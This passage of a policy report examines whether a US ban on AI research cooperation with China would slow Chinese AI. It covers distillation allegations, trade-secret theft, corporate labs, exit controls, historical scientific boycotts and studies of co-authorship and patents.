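L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole reply. L is small when the student is likely to write the same reply. Without access to the teacher's weights or code, the student picks up habits that were expensive to create, especially if the replies show the teacher's reasoning step by step.

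On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

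The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide the customer's identity and spread their requests across pools of accounts. StepFun used its employees' accounts. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. American companies had made similar complaints in February, when Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

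The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign helped train its V3 and R1 models, and listed GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the targets. Those three came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they can only have helped with later updates. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot could have collected a great many answers in that time, but Fable 5 was probably one of many sources. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models.

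The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction.

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day that the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In an earlier statement, after the accusations over Kimi K3, the ministry had flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

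The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary. Using thousands of false accounts to get around a supplier's terms is a separate issue, which the ministry doesn't address in its reply beyond calling some of those terms unfair.

A halt to research cooperation would leave this channel open, because nobody on the American side agrees to the exchange. It might close one lawful route. Reuters' *Microsoft retreats in China* reports that Microsoft sells Chinese businesses access to models from OpenAI, which doesn't serve China itself. S. 321's trade ban would probably end those sales. The companies' own security teams would have to deal with the rest. The agencies advised them to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and for groups of accounts that behave alike, and to share what they find with competitors. They also suggested quietly giving suspected distillers worse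 answers, but a hospital or bank with heavy, legitimate use could get worse answers too, without being told.

### Theft

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI supercomputers between May 2022 and April 2023, according to prosecutors. He got the files past Google's controls by pasting them into Apple Notes, converting them to PDFs and uploading those to his personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be in the United States (Particle.news, *San Francisco Jury Convicts Ex-Google Engineer of AI Trade-Secret Theft*). In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

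A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Justice Department presented the case as theft for the benefit of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

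On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That is a light sentence for what prosecutors described as a plan to replicate Google's computing platform. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

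Ding's case has little to do with research cooperation. He worked for an American employer, had permission to see much of what he took, and broke a law that already existed. A ban on joint papers with Tsinghua would have made no difference. The clues were in Google's own records: unusual copying, uploads to a private account, and use of his badge while he was abroad. Better security inside laboratories, which a halt would not provide, might have caught him earlier. A halt could even make theft more attractive, because a Chinese company that can no longer learn something from a co-author has more reason to pay an insider for it.

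### American laboratories in China

A ban would most affect the research laboratories that American companies run in China, of which the most important has been Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft opened it in Beijing in 1998, and for two decades it gave young Chinese scientists a place to do world-class research without leaving home. WireScreen (2026), a company that analyses Chinese business data, profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at this laboratory. The 16 include the chief executives of StepFun and SenseTime. Tech Buzz China found that the largest single overseas influence on researchers at Chinese AI laboratories comes through Microsoft Research Asia, even though it is in Beijing and most of its staff are Chinese.

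S. 321 would be fairly simple to enforce against Microsoft, because a company with a known address, a payroll and shareholders couldn't hide several hundred scientists from a prosecutor.

What happens to those scientists is a bigger problem. Microsoft has already run a partial test. Reuters reports that the company considered closing the laboratory and decided to move some of its best people instead. In 2024 it offered 1,000 top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do equally advanced work and stay near their families. (TrendForce, citing earlier press reports, puts the number of offers at 700 to 800.)

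If a closure went the same way, China would at once gain the people whom the United States had wanted to stop teaching. They would bring what Microsoft had taught them, and Microsoft would lose control over their later work. Supporters of closure can reasonably answer that China would have gained many of them anyway, and that closing the laboratory would at least stop it from training more. But the training is probably less valuable than it used to be, because US export controls already keep Microsoft's engineers in China away from the most advanced chips and models, and Chinese companies now offer good training of their own.

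Some companies have reduced their research in China without a ban. IBM closed its Chinese research and development division after 32 years, cutting about 1,600 jobs, according to reports that TrendForce cites. Microsoft has cut back more slowly, and Microsoft Research Asia still lists the Beijing laboratory on its website.

### Partners in third countries

Microsoft Research Asia has also opened laboratories in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. The Singapore laboratory, the newest, spent its first year building ties with government, universities and industry, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). S. 321 would still let Microsoft staff such a laboratory with Chinese citizens and have them work with colleagues in Seattle. Those employees could later return to China, as could Chinese citizens on the Seattle staff.

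Universities provide a second route. An American professor could write a paper with someone at the National University of Singapore, who could discuss the same ideas with researchers at Tsinghua the following week. The American would commit an offence only if they intended the transfer, which is difficult to prove if the Singaporean colleague has an honest reason to talk to both. Prosecutors might look for papers in which a Singaporean author works first with Americans and then with researchers in Beijing on nearly identical problems, but a normal research career can show the same pattern. Singapore would need its own ban to close this route.

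Tens of thousands of Russian software engineers moved abroad after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A ban based on employer would still let those in Yerevan or Belgrade work with Americans, while one based on nationality would shut out people who left partly because they opposed the war.

Companies can cross borders too. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind an AI agent called Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. The move would probably have taken Manus outside S. 321's ban, but China's government stopped the deal.

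### China's own exit controls

In March 2026 Chinese officials summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). When Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the company in April, Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities had noted the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology. By August Meta was preparing to undo the purchase completely.

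Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the day Meta bought the company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). But deleting data cannot remove what Meta's engineers and the Manus team learned from each other in the seven months after the purchase.

Beijing has since broadened this kind of control. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Investment rules that took effect on July 1 restrict companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

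Further rules, State Council Order No. 841, came into force on September 15. They let the Commerce Ministry and other central authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed the order, note that officials can't restrict someone merely because of their job or employer, and must normally give written reasons. Officials can skip this notice in national security cases, and the order sets no fixed limit on how long a ban lasts. Song and Guan advise companies to review the position of employees who plan to join a foreign competitor or take part in joint research abroad.

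These measures show that a government can stop people from moving if it is willing to take away their freedom to travel. They also mean that a US halt would add less, because a DeepSeek engineer who can't get permission to fly to a conference in San Diego can't exchange ideas with Americans there. The controls don't stop Chinese researchers in the United States from going home, but they may help the United States keep them, since someone at Google considering a job in Beijing must now ask whether they could ever leave again.

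The table shows how a broad ban on research cooperation would affect each channel, assuming the United States enforced it and its allies did not adopt bans of their own.

| Channel | Effect of a ban | What enforcement would need | How evasion might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint projects with institutions in China | Close | Disclosure of foreign work, with audits | Undeclared consulting; helpers whose names are missing from papers |
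| American companies' laboratories in China | Close | Company filings and payroll records | Former staff doing the same work for a contractor |
| Partners in third countries | Narrow | Matching bans abroad | The same author working on one problem with both sides; companies that have just moved their headquarters |
| People changing jobs or going home | Narrow: contact afterwards, not the move | Visa refusals or exit controls to stop the move | Private contact with former colleagues; unexplained travel |
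| Open-weight models | Narrow at most: future American releases | A block on release to everyone | New models with an older model's structure or mistakes |
| Published papers | Leave open | Secrecy before publication | No evasion needed |
| Distillation | Leave open | Identity checks and shared warnings among AI companies | Pools of similar accounts with very heavy use |
| Theft | Leave open | Tighter access and monitoring inside companies | Unusual copying; an employee's undeclared foreign company |

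## What happened when scientific ties were cut before?

A ban on research cooperation could still slow a country whose scientists depend on working with Americans, even if it did nothing about papers, distillation and theft. Earlier breaks in scientific contact give some idea of how much. Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues after the First World War. Congress has kept NASA from working bilaterally with China since 2011. Western governments and universities cut scientific ties with Russia in 2022, and in March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS briefly shut out many Chinese institutions. None of these fully halted cooperation on AI research, and the effect on scientists' output is best measured for the boycott after the First World War.

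### The boycott of German and Austrian science

Just before the First World War ended, Allied scientists announced that they would not resume personal relations with enemy scientists until the Central Powers had rejoined "the concert of civilized nations". More than 200 scientists from 12 Allied countries then founded the International Research Council to run international science without them. The Allied scientists wanted to punish German scientists for war work such as developing poison gas, and for statements such as the manifesto of October 1914, in which 93 German intellectuals defended the army's conduct in Belgium.

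The boycott of German scientists was strict at first and then weakened. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, report that the ban covered every international conference in 1919, about 85% of them in 1920 and about half by 1924. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924. Journals also arrived more slowly. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger used date stamps in Harvard's library to calculate that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still 100 days in the early 1920s.

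Scientists soon cited recent enemy research much less. Its share of citations fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to research from home, a drop equal to about 85% of its pre-war level. Allied authors probably hadn't seen the new German work, rather than knowing it and refusing to cite it, because citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately.

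To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using data from 1905 to 1930. Average output fell during the war and the boycott. To separate the effect of lost contact from the war's other effects, the researchers compared scientists in fields that had relied on top research from the enemy camp with those in fields that had relied on top research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German research, and 32% of their pre-war citations to top research were to work from the enemy camp. For American biologists, the figure was 6%.

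In simplified form, their model is

Y = β₁(E × P) + β₂(A × P) + s + t + controls

Y is the number of papers a scientist published in a year, measured in standard deviations. E is the share of all pre-war citations in the scientist's field and country that went to top research in the enemy camp, and A is the same share for foreign countries on the scientist's own side. P is 1 after 1914 and 0 before, s accounts for permanent differences between scientists, and t accounts for anything that affected all scientists in a given year. A negative β₁ means that scientists who had relied more on enemy research lost more output than those who had relied on research from home.

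When "top research" means the 1% of papers that later scientists cited most, β₁ is −1.727, so each extra 10 percentage points of reliance on the enemy's top research reduced output by about 0.17 standard deviations a year. American biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year, or roughly a third fewer, than if their output had kept pace with that of biologists. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell from about one in a thousand each year to almost zero. Scientists in fields that relied heavily on enemy research also coined fewer of the terms that later appeared in patents.

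The effect was about twice as large for reliance on the top 1% of research as for the top 3%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, but the less productive half lost a larger share of its prewar output.

The study doesn't show which side suffered more, because its main estimates combine scientists from both camps. Iaria and colleagues did run a separate estimate for the United States, where output in the fields that had relied on enemy research fell sharply after 1914 and did not recover until 1930. So the boycott harmed at least one country on the side that imposed it. German scientists still did major work. Werner Heisenberg worked out the first version of quantum mechanics at Göttingen in 1925, while the boycott was still in force. Three years earlier he had heard Niels Bohr, from neutral Denmark, lecture there on the structure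 of the atom.

The boycott's effects are also hard to separate from the war's. Iaria and colleagues got similar results after allowing for war deaths and after leaving out chemists, the scientists most involved in weapons work, so general disruption is less likely to explain the fall. But their main estimate combines all the years after 1914, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the boycott did on its own. Citations to enemy research were at least as low during the boycott as during the war, which suggests that the boycott prolonged the break. Scientists who had relied on their allies' best work seem to have lost about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy's, but for the top 1% of research this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

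In 1922, the Allies rejected a proposal from neutral scientists to readmit the Allies' former enemies. They gave up the boycott in June 1926, but the German academies declined the invitation to join the Council. Individual scientists returned sooner, and in 1928 Germany sent 106 mathematicians to the congress in Bologna, the largest delegation after Italy's.

This case resembles a halt on AGI-enabling research in that it separated countries that were each producing some of the best work in the world. But a physicist whom the Allies kept out of a conference in 1921 also had to wait months for foreign journals, whereas published papers now reach Beijing at once. A halt now would mostly cut off tacit knowledge, so the loss would probably be well below a third of output. The loss may be larger for methods that the leading companies keep to themselves, since personal contact is one of the few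 ways to learn about those.

### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, wrote the Wolf Amendment in 2011. It stops NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises the work or the FBI certifies that it poses no risk to national security. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* explains that the ban applies even if the partners exchange no money. Congress renewed the amendment in January 2026.

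The Wolf Amendment is a long-running American restriction that comes close to a full halt, though only for NASA's money. It covers partners anywhere in China, whether or not they have military ties, but it doesn't cover multilateral projects. NASA treats a paper as bilateral if all its authors work at American and Chinese institutions, so adding a co-author in Britain could take the same research outside the ban.

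China's space programme has advanced considerably since then. In 2019 China became the first country to land a probe on the far side of the Moon, and in 2021 it landed a rover on Mars. It completed its Tiangong space station in 2022 and brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. It plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030.

This record shows that China didn't need NASA to become a leading space power. The ban's effect is still unclear, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved with American help. The ban also wasn't a sharp break in 2011, because the two countries had done little together in space before then, the United States had tightened its export rules for satellites in 1999, and China had bought Russian technology for its crewed spacecraft. Some of China's drive for independence may come from being shut out, much as Britain built its own atomic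 bomb after the United States cut it off from nuclear research in 1946.

Supporters can answer that the United States is still ahead. John Moolenaar called it "the world leader in space exploration" after the Artemis II mission around the Moon, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026). But that lead also depends on NASA's budget and on private rocket companies, so it shows little about what the ban contributed.

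The harm to American science is easier to see in particular cases. In 2020 China brought back the first Moon samples collected since 1976. Before American scientists with NASA grants could apply to study them, NASA had to go through the certification process, which took until late 2023. Meanwhile European scientists worked with China directly, and China's 2024 mission to the far side of the Moon carried French, Italian and Swedish instruments.

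Officials have also applied the ban too broadly. In 2013 NASA's Ames Research Center in California turned away Chinese nationals who wanted to attend a conference on planets around other stars. Several prominent American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment covered bilateral meetings, not Chinese individuals at an international conference, and the agency let the people it had rejected apply again.

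In other cases, researchers seem to have ignored the amendment. *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a May 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, said that NASA had issued fewer than 50 certifications in 15 years. Yet the committee's staff found hundreds of papers from the past decade based on work that may have broken the law. They searched a publications database for papers that acknowledged NASA and whose authors all worked in the United States or China. They read the acknowledgements in the more than 2,000 results and set aside papers that had only used NASA's public data.

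Several of the papers are about AI. One from 2025, by researchers at Peking University and Marshall University in West Virginia, is about swarms of robots. A 2026 paper on reinforcement learning has authors at Baylor University in Texas and two universities in Jiangsu. Michigan State University's grants office explained the ban in a 2020 newsletter, but in 2025 a machine-learning paper with Michigan State and Chinese authors acknowledged a NASA award to the university.

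The "hundreds" of breaches are suspected, not proven. The Baylor paper cites a NASA award to the University of Michigan, though none of its authors works there, and the committee could only guess at the connection. Researchers sometimes thank all their funders, including those that didn't pay for the paper. The committee reasonably replies that if NASA didn't fund the work, the acknowledgement is wrong, which is also a problem.

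The breaches probably happened mainly because almost nobody checked for them. NASA relied on universities to certify their own compliance, and for years it had no proper research security programme and didn't systematically monitor grants after awarding them. One of the few known penalties came in December 2024, when the University of Delaware settled a civil case over a professor's undisclosed Chinese affiliations. The China Initiative, by contrast, had targeted individual academics. NASA has since set up a research security office, which the committee praised as a model for other agencies. The committee also wants NASA's inspector general and the Justice Department to form a joint task force to investigate possible violations, according to Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

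The lesson about enforcement applies to AI better than the lesson about China's progress. Space programmes depend on rockets and decades of state spending, so a few joint papers were never likely to make much difference. AI research is cheaper to start, and a single idea about training can spread through the field in weeks. But NASA missed hundreds of papers that openly named their funder and their Chinese authors, and a government enforcing S. 321 would have more trouble with privately funded work, which often names no grant. The much heavier penalties in S. 321 would deter many people without any inspection, but they would probably also lead universities to forbid lawful work, as Ames did.

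### The break with Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Western institutions cut ties faster than they had with any major scientific country since the First World War. The day after the invasion, MIT ended its partnership with the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, or Skoltech, which it had helped found near Moscow in 2011. The same day, Germany's main science organisations called for a freeze on work with Russian state institutions. Within a week, the country's largest research funder, the DFG, had suspended all its German-Russian projects. It had spent over €110 million on more than 300 such projects in the previous three years.

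In March 2022 the European Commission stopped paying Russian organisations under its research programmes and kept them out of new projects, though individual Russian scientists could still apply for some European grants. In June the White House told federal agencies and national laboratories to wind down projects with institutes linked to the Russian government, but left American universities to decide for themselves.

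CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took much longer. Its member states decided in 2022 to let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire, which it did on November 30, 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutions lost their access. But CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre in Dubna, north of Moscow, so some scientists working in Russia could continue. Others kept their access by finding jobs at institutes elsewhere.

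The West's losses were largest where the two sides had shared equipment. Germany switched off eROSITA, its X-ray telescope on a Russian satellite, two days after the invasion and has not resumed its sky survey. The European Space Agency had planned to launch a Mars rover that September on a Russian rocket, with a Russian landing platform, and now has to wait until at least 2028. CERN and its members had to replace about 40 million Swiss francs in Russian contributions to an upgrade of its main particle collider.

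Russia lost scientists as well as foreign partners. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a newspaper in exile, used researchers' public profiles on the ORCID website to count at least 2,500 scientists who had left Russia by early 2024. That is probably too low, since many scientists have no profile or don't update it. The count also doesn't show how many left because scientific ties were cut. Some were avoiding conscription or opposed the war, and would have left anyway.

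The number of Russian papers in the main international databases has fallen since 2021, along with joint work with Americans and Germans. But the drop in indexed papers overstates any decline in research. In March 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirement that scientists publish in journals that these databases cover, and some research that would once have gone to an international journal now appears in a Russian one.

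Russian scientists also turned to China, which has replaced the United States and Germany as their main foreign partner. The invasion left Russian institutions with fewer alternatives, but it can't explain the whole shift, because Russian AI research was already moving closer to China's before 2022. If the West cut China off, China would have no partner of comparable size to turn to, but it would also have less need for one, since it has far more researchers and money than Russia.

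There is little American AI research with Russia left to stop. In August 2022 the US government put Skoltech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, two of Russia's main centres for machine learning, on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, with which Americans can do almost no business. It had added Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat language model, in April. An American who wanted to work on large models with a leading Russian group would already need legal advice on sanctions. A new ban would mainly affect occasional papers written with universities that are not on the list, and contact with individual Russians.

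The break with Russia is still in force, so its long-term effects are unknown. It does show that many countries can cut institutional ties within weeks. But the invasion of Ukraine had just given them a common reason to act, and Russia was a small research partner for most of them. Western governments also meant to punish and isolate Russia, not to slow a competitor in one technology. They could consider the policy a success even if Russian AI research continued as before, whereas a halt aimed at AGI would have failed if Chinese research did so.

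### The NeurIPS dispute

The March 2026 dispute at NeurIPS is the closest of these cases to AGI-enabling research and by far the shortest. The conference had previously turned away only institutions on the Specially Designated Nationals list. In the 2026 handbook, the organisers linked to a much broader database and said they could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026).

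Estimates of how many Chinese organisations this affected vary widely. The Wire China reported dozens, including the facial-recognition companies Megvii and CloudWalk. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) put the number at about 873, which probably includes many companies that would never submit a paper to an AI conference.

Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers or do other academic work for the conference, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Some Chinese scientists refused invitations to help run the review process. The China Association for Science and Technology withdrew its travel funding on March 27 and said in its *Statement* (2026) that the money would go to Chinese conferences,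 or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars".

The organisers gave way later on the day of that announcement, Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said that it had never intended to go beyond what the law required. That may well be true, since the broader rule did not obviously benefit the conference. But the boycott gave the organisers a strong reason to correct the mistake quickly. The conference needs a lot of unpaid work to review thousands of papers, and losing Chinese reviewers and authors would have hurt it far more than it would have hurt the US government, whose sanctions had caused the trouble.

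The rule has gone back to the narrower list, but it is still strict about affiliation. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page rules out papers by listed institutions and by anyone the organisers reasonably believe is affiliated with one. On that wording, a researcher at Megvii can submit a paper but one at Skoltech can't. The page also mistakenly places the office that keeps the list in the State Department rather than the Treasury. The error is small, but it suggests that the organisers of a scientific conference may not be well equipped to interpret sanctions law.

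The apology did not end all the Chinese measures, but the boycott seems to have been incomplete. The conference, which opens in Sydney on December 6, lists a tutorial chair from Peking University. A count of this year's Chinese authors would be a better test, especially if it separated those who depend on government travel money from those at private companies, who can ignore the association more easily.

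The rule lasted only four days, too short to affect anyone's research output, so the dispute offers no evidence on whether a halt would slow China. It is better evidence on retaliation, because China's scientific bodies responded to a restriction on some institutions by discouraging all their members from taking part. They could do this immediately because they control funding and the credit scientists get for papers. NeurIPS could end the dispute by dropping the broader rule, which no law had required. If Congress passed S. 321, the organisers would not have that option, and the Chinese associations would have good reason to build rival conferences at home.

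The boycott after 1918 gives some idea of what separate conferences might do to the field. Iaria and colleagues used software to compare the subjects of paper titles and found that research in the two camps became less similar after 1914, by about half a standard deviation relative to research from home. The gap began to narrow in the 1920s but did not close until 1930, four years after the Allies let the Germans back in.

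## Would a halt slow China, and what would the United States lose?

A full halt would probably slow Chinese AI research by several percent and American research by somewhat less. Over two years, that might add about a month to the American lead, which recent estimates put between almost nothing and about ten months. These figures are rough because nobody has tried halting cooperation on AI research. The best available evidence comes from studies of Chinese patents, of joint papers, and of scientists in both countries after the US government began investigating academics with Chinese ties in 2018.

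### Where Chinese inventors get their science

Supporters of a halt assume that Chinese technology still depends on American research. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, tested this with patents. They couldn't rely on the papers that Chinese patents cite, because those citations favour Chinese-language work, so they looked for shared vocabulary instead:

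1. They took machine translations of the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents.
2. They searched these for scientific phrases, using a dictionary of more than 27 million terms that first appeared in research papers after 1900.
3. They linked each patent to every journal article in their sample that had used the same phrase at least a year earlier. If 50 articles used it, each received a fiftieth of the link.
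4. They assigned each article to the country of its last author, who in many fields runs the laboratory, and added up each country's share.

A battery patent, for example, might share the phrases "layered oxide structure" and "copper redox" with earlier papers. The search connected 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers through 2.3 million phrases.

For patents from 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1% of the links between patents and papers, and American papers for 32%. China moved ahead in 2021, and for patents from 2025 its share was 26%, against 17% for the United States. China's lead was smaller in the most cited journals (27% against 22%). It was larger for very specific knowledge, where a patent and a paper shared a combination of at least four phrases (41% against 12%).

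By 2025, Chinese patents in AI, semiconductors and six other fields that the US government considers critical had more in common with Chinese papers than with American papers. American papers kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing, the last of which matters for training large models. Across all the critical fields, the Chinese share was 24% and the American share was 18%.

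A country can publish a lot about an idea without having thought of it first, so Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the first paper that used it. Among phrases more than ten years old at the time of the patent, 41% came from the United States and only 3% from China, and these shares have hardly changed since 2000. Among newer phrases, China's share rose from 7% to 46% while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. Chen and Esposito conclude that the United States has little left to withhold through restrictions, because the old American ideas reached China long ago and China now produces most of the new ones it uses. "Most" slightly overstates 46%, but China's share is well ahead of that of any other single source they compare it with.

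Counting new phrases is an imperfect measure of newness, though, because a new term for a small variation on a known method counts as much as the name of a real discovery. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses tens of millions of papers to separate two kinds of leadership. For about a decade, China has led in areas that many scientists were about to enter, while Western countries have led in work that took science in unexpected directions. If AGI requires a surprising idea, the Western strength may matter more than the count of new phrases suggests.

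### What patents can't show about AGI

Sharing a phrase with a paper does not prove that an inventor relied on it. Suppose 100 papers use a phrase, 26 of them Chinese and 17 American, and the inventor has read only one, which is American. The method still attributes 26% of the link to China. As China publishes more, its share rises even if Chinese inventors keep reading the same American papers. However, earlier research found that such links agree well with research managers' own accounts of their reliance on science.

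The method suits AI less well than batteries. The data on papers end in January 2024, so the 2025 figures compare new patents with research at least a year older. The sample also consists of journal articles, but AI researchers mostly publish at conferences and post preprints. An idea that an American laboratory first presented at NeurIPS could count as Chinese if a Chinese team was the first to mention it in a journal.

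Patents also reveal little about how companies train frontier models. Patenting an invention means making it public, and a laboratory with a better training method usually prefers to keep it secret. The 14 leading Chinese organisations that Chen and Esposito examined separately include Huawei, Tencent, the carmaker BYD and a state electricity company, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Even a much higher American share wouldn't show that a halt would work, because Chinese inventors could still read American papers. The patent study is good evidence against the general claim that Chinese technology can't advance without American science, but much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, which a ban on joint work would restrict.

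### What the China Initiative did to Chinese research

The China Initiative was the closest thing to a trial run of a halt. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Scientific Isolation?* to estimate how much Chinese scientists need American co-authors. They followed 23,662 researchers in China who had worked a lot with Americans but not with Europeans, and compared them with researchers who had worked a lot with Europeans but not with Americans. Both groups lived through the pandemic and China's research boom, so a difference that appeared after 2018 probably came from American policy.

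The researchers with American ties published only about 1% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. But citations to their work fell by about 6%, and the number of papers they published in the top 5% of journals fell by about 9%. They found other co-authors, but these were less distinguished. Citations from within China fell too, so American reluctance to cite Chinese work can't explain the whole drop.

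The most successful Chinese researchers lost the most, especially in fields that Americans dominate. It also mattered what the American had done on the project. Chinese scientists whose American partners were usually the last, senior author lost 23% of their top-journal papers. Those whose partners were usually in the middle of the list lost almost nothing. (This comparison leaves out computer science, where authors often appear in alphabetical order.)

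If so, a halt would hurt China less now than in 2018, because Chinese scientists lead more of the joint work. *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science* (Wu, Esposito and Evans, 2024) used a machine-learning model to estimate who had led each of nearly six million international teams. The share of US-China team leaders who worked in China rose from about 30% in 2010 to 45% in 2023. If that trend continued, the two countries would supply equal numbers of leaders in 2027 or 2028, and in AI before 2030.

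China is catching up in its share of team leaders partly by supplying more scientists. Wu and colleagues also subtracted each country's share of the supporting scientists from its share of the leaders, and on that measure China would not catch up with the United States until after 2087. That forecast deserves little trust because it extends a trend for 60 years, but the United States is ahead on this measure now. Many Chinese scientists still join American teams in supporting roles, and junior members may learn more from a team than its leader does.

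### From the China Initiative to a full halt

Aghion and colleagues followed the 5% of researchers in China who relied most on Americans. These researchers kept working with some Americans, so to estimate the effect of ending all collaboration, the economists compared the researchers' total loss with the American contribution they lost. If one of a paper's four authors is American, the American contribution is a quarter of a paper. The total loss was nearly four times the American contribution, which in this example is almost the whole paper.

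By 2021, American co-authors accounted for 2.4% of Chinese publications, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. Multiplying that share by 3.7, the ratio for publications, gives a loss of 8.9%. The same method gives a loss of 13.6% for citations (a 4% share and a ratio of 3.4) and 28% for top-journal papers (a 7% share and a ratio of 4).

These estimates are more likely too high than too low. Aghion and colleagues mention a study with a similar design that found a considerably smaller effect. All the figures cover science in general, and researchers who relied less on Americans can presumably replace them more easily. In AI, *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese authors had written more than 70% of the country's papers without a foreign partner, and less than 12% with Americans.

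A halt would mainly affect a small group within that 12%. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote about 54% of their later papers with Americans, compared with under 3% for similar scientists in China who hadn't made that move.

China might also lose nothing measurable. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese scientists who had mostly built on American research with those who had mostly built on British research. After 2016, Chinese papers cited American work less, with a drop of 10 to 12% for recent papers. But the scientists who had relied on American research published as much as the others.

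This conflicts less with Aghion and colleagues' results than it seems to. Flynn and colleagues counted papers, and Aghion and colleagues also found almost no change in the number of papers, only in their quality. The studies also differ in that Flynn and colleagues followed scientists who had read American work, while Aghion and colleagues followed scientists who had worked with Americans. If losing a co-author does more harm than reading fewer American papers, that supports the argument that working together passes on something a paper doesn't.

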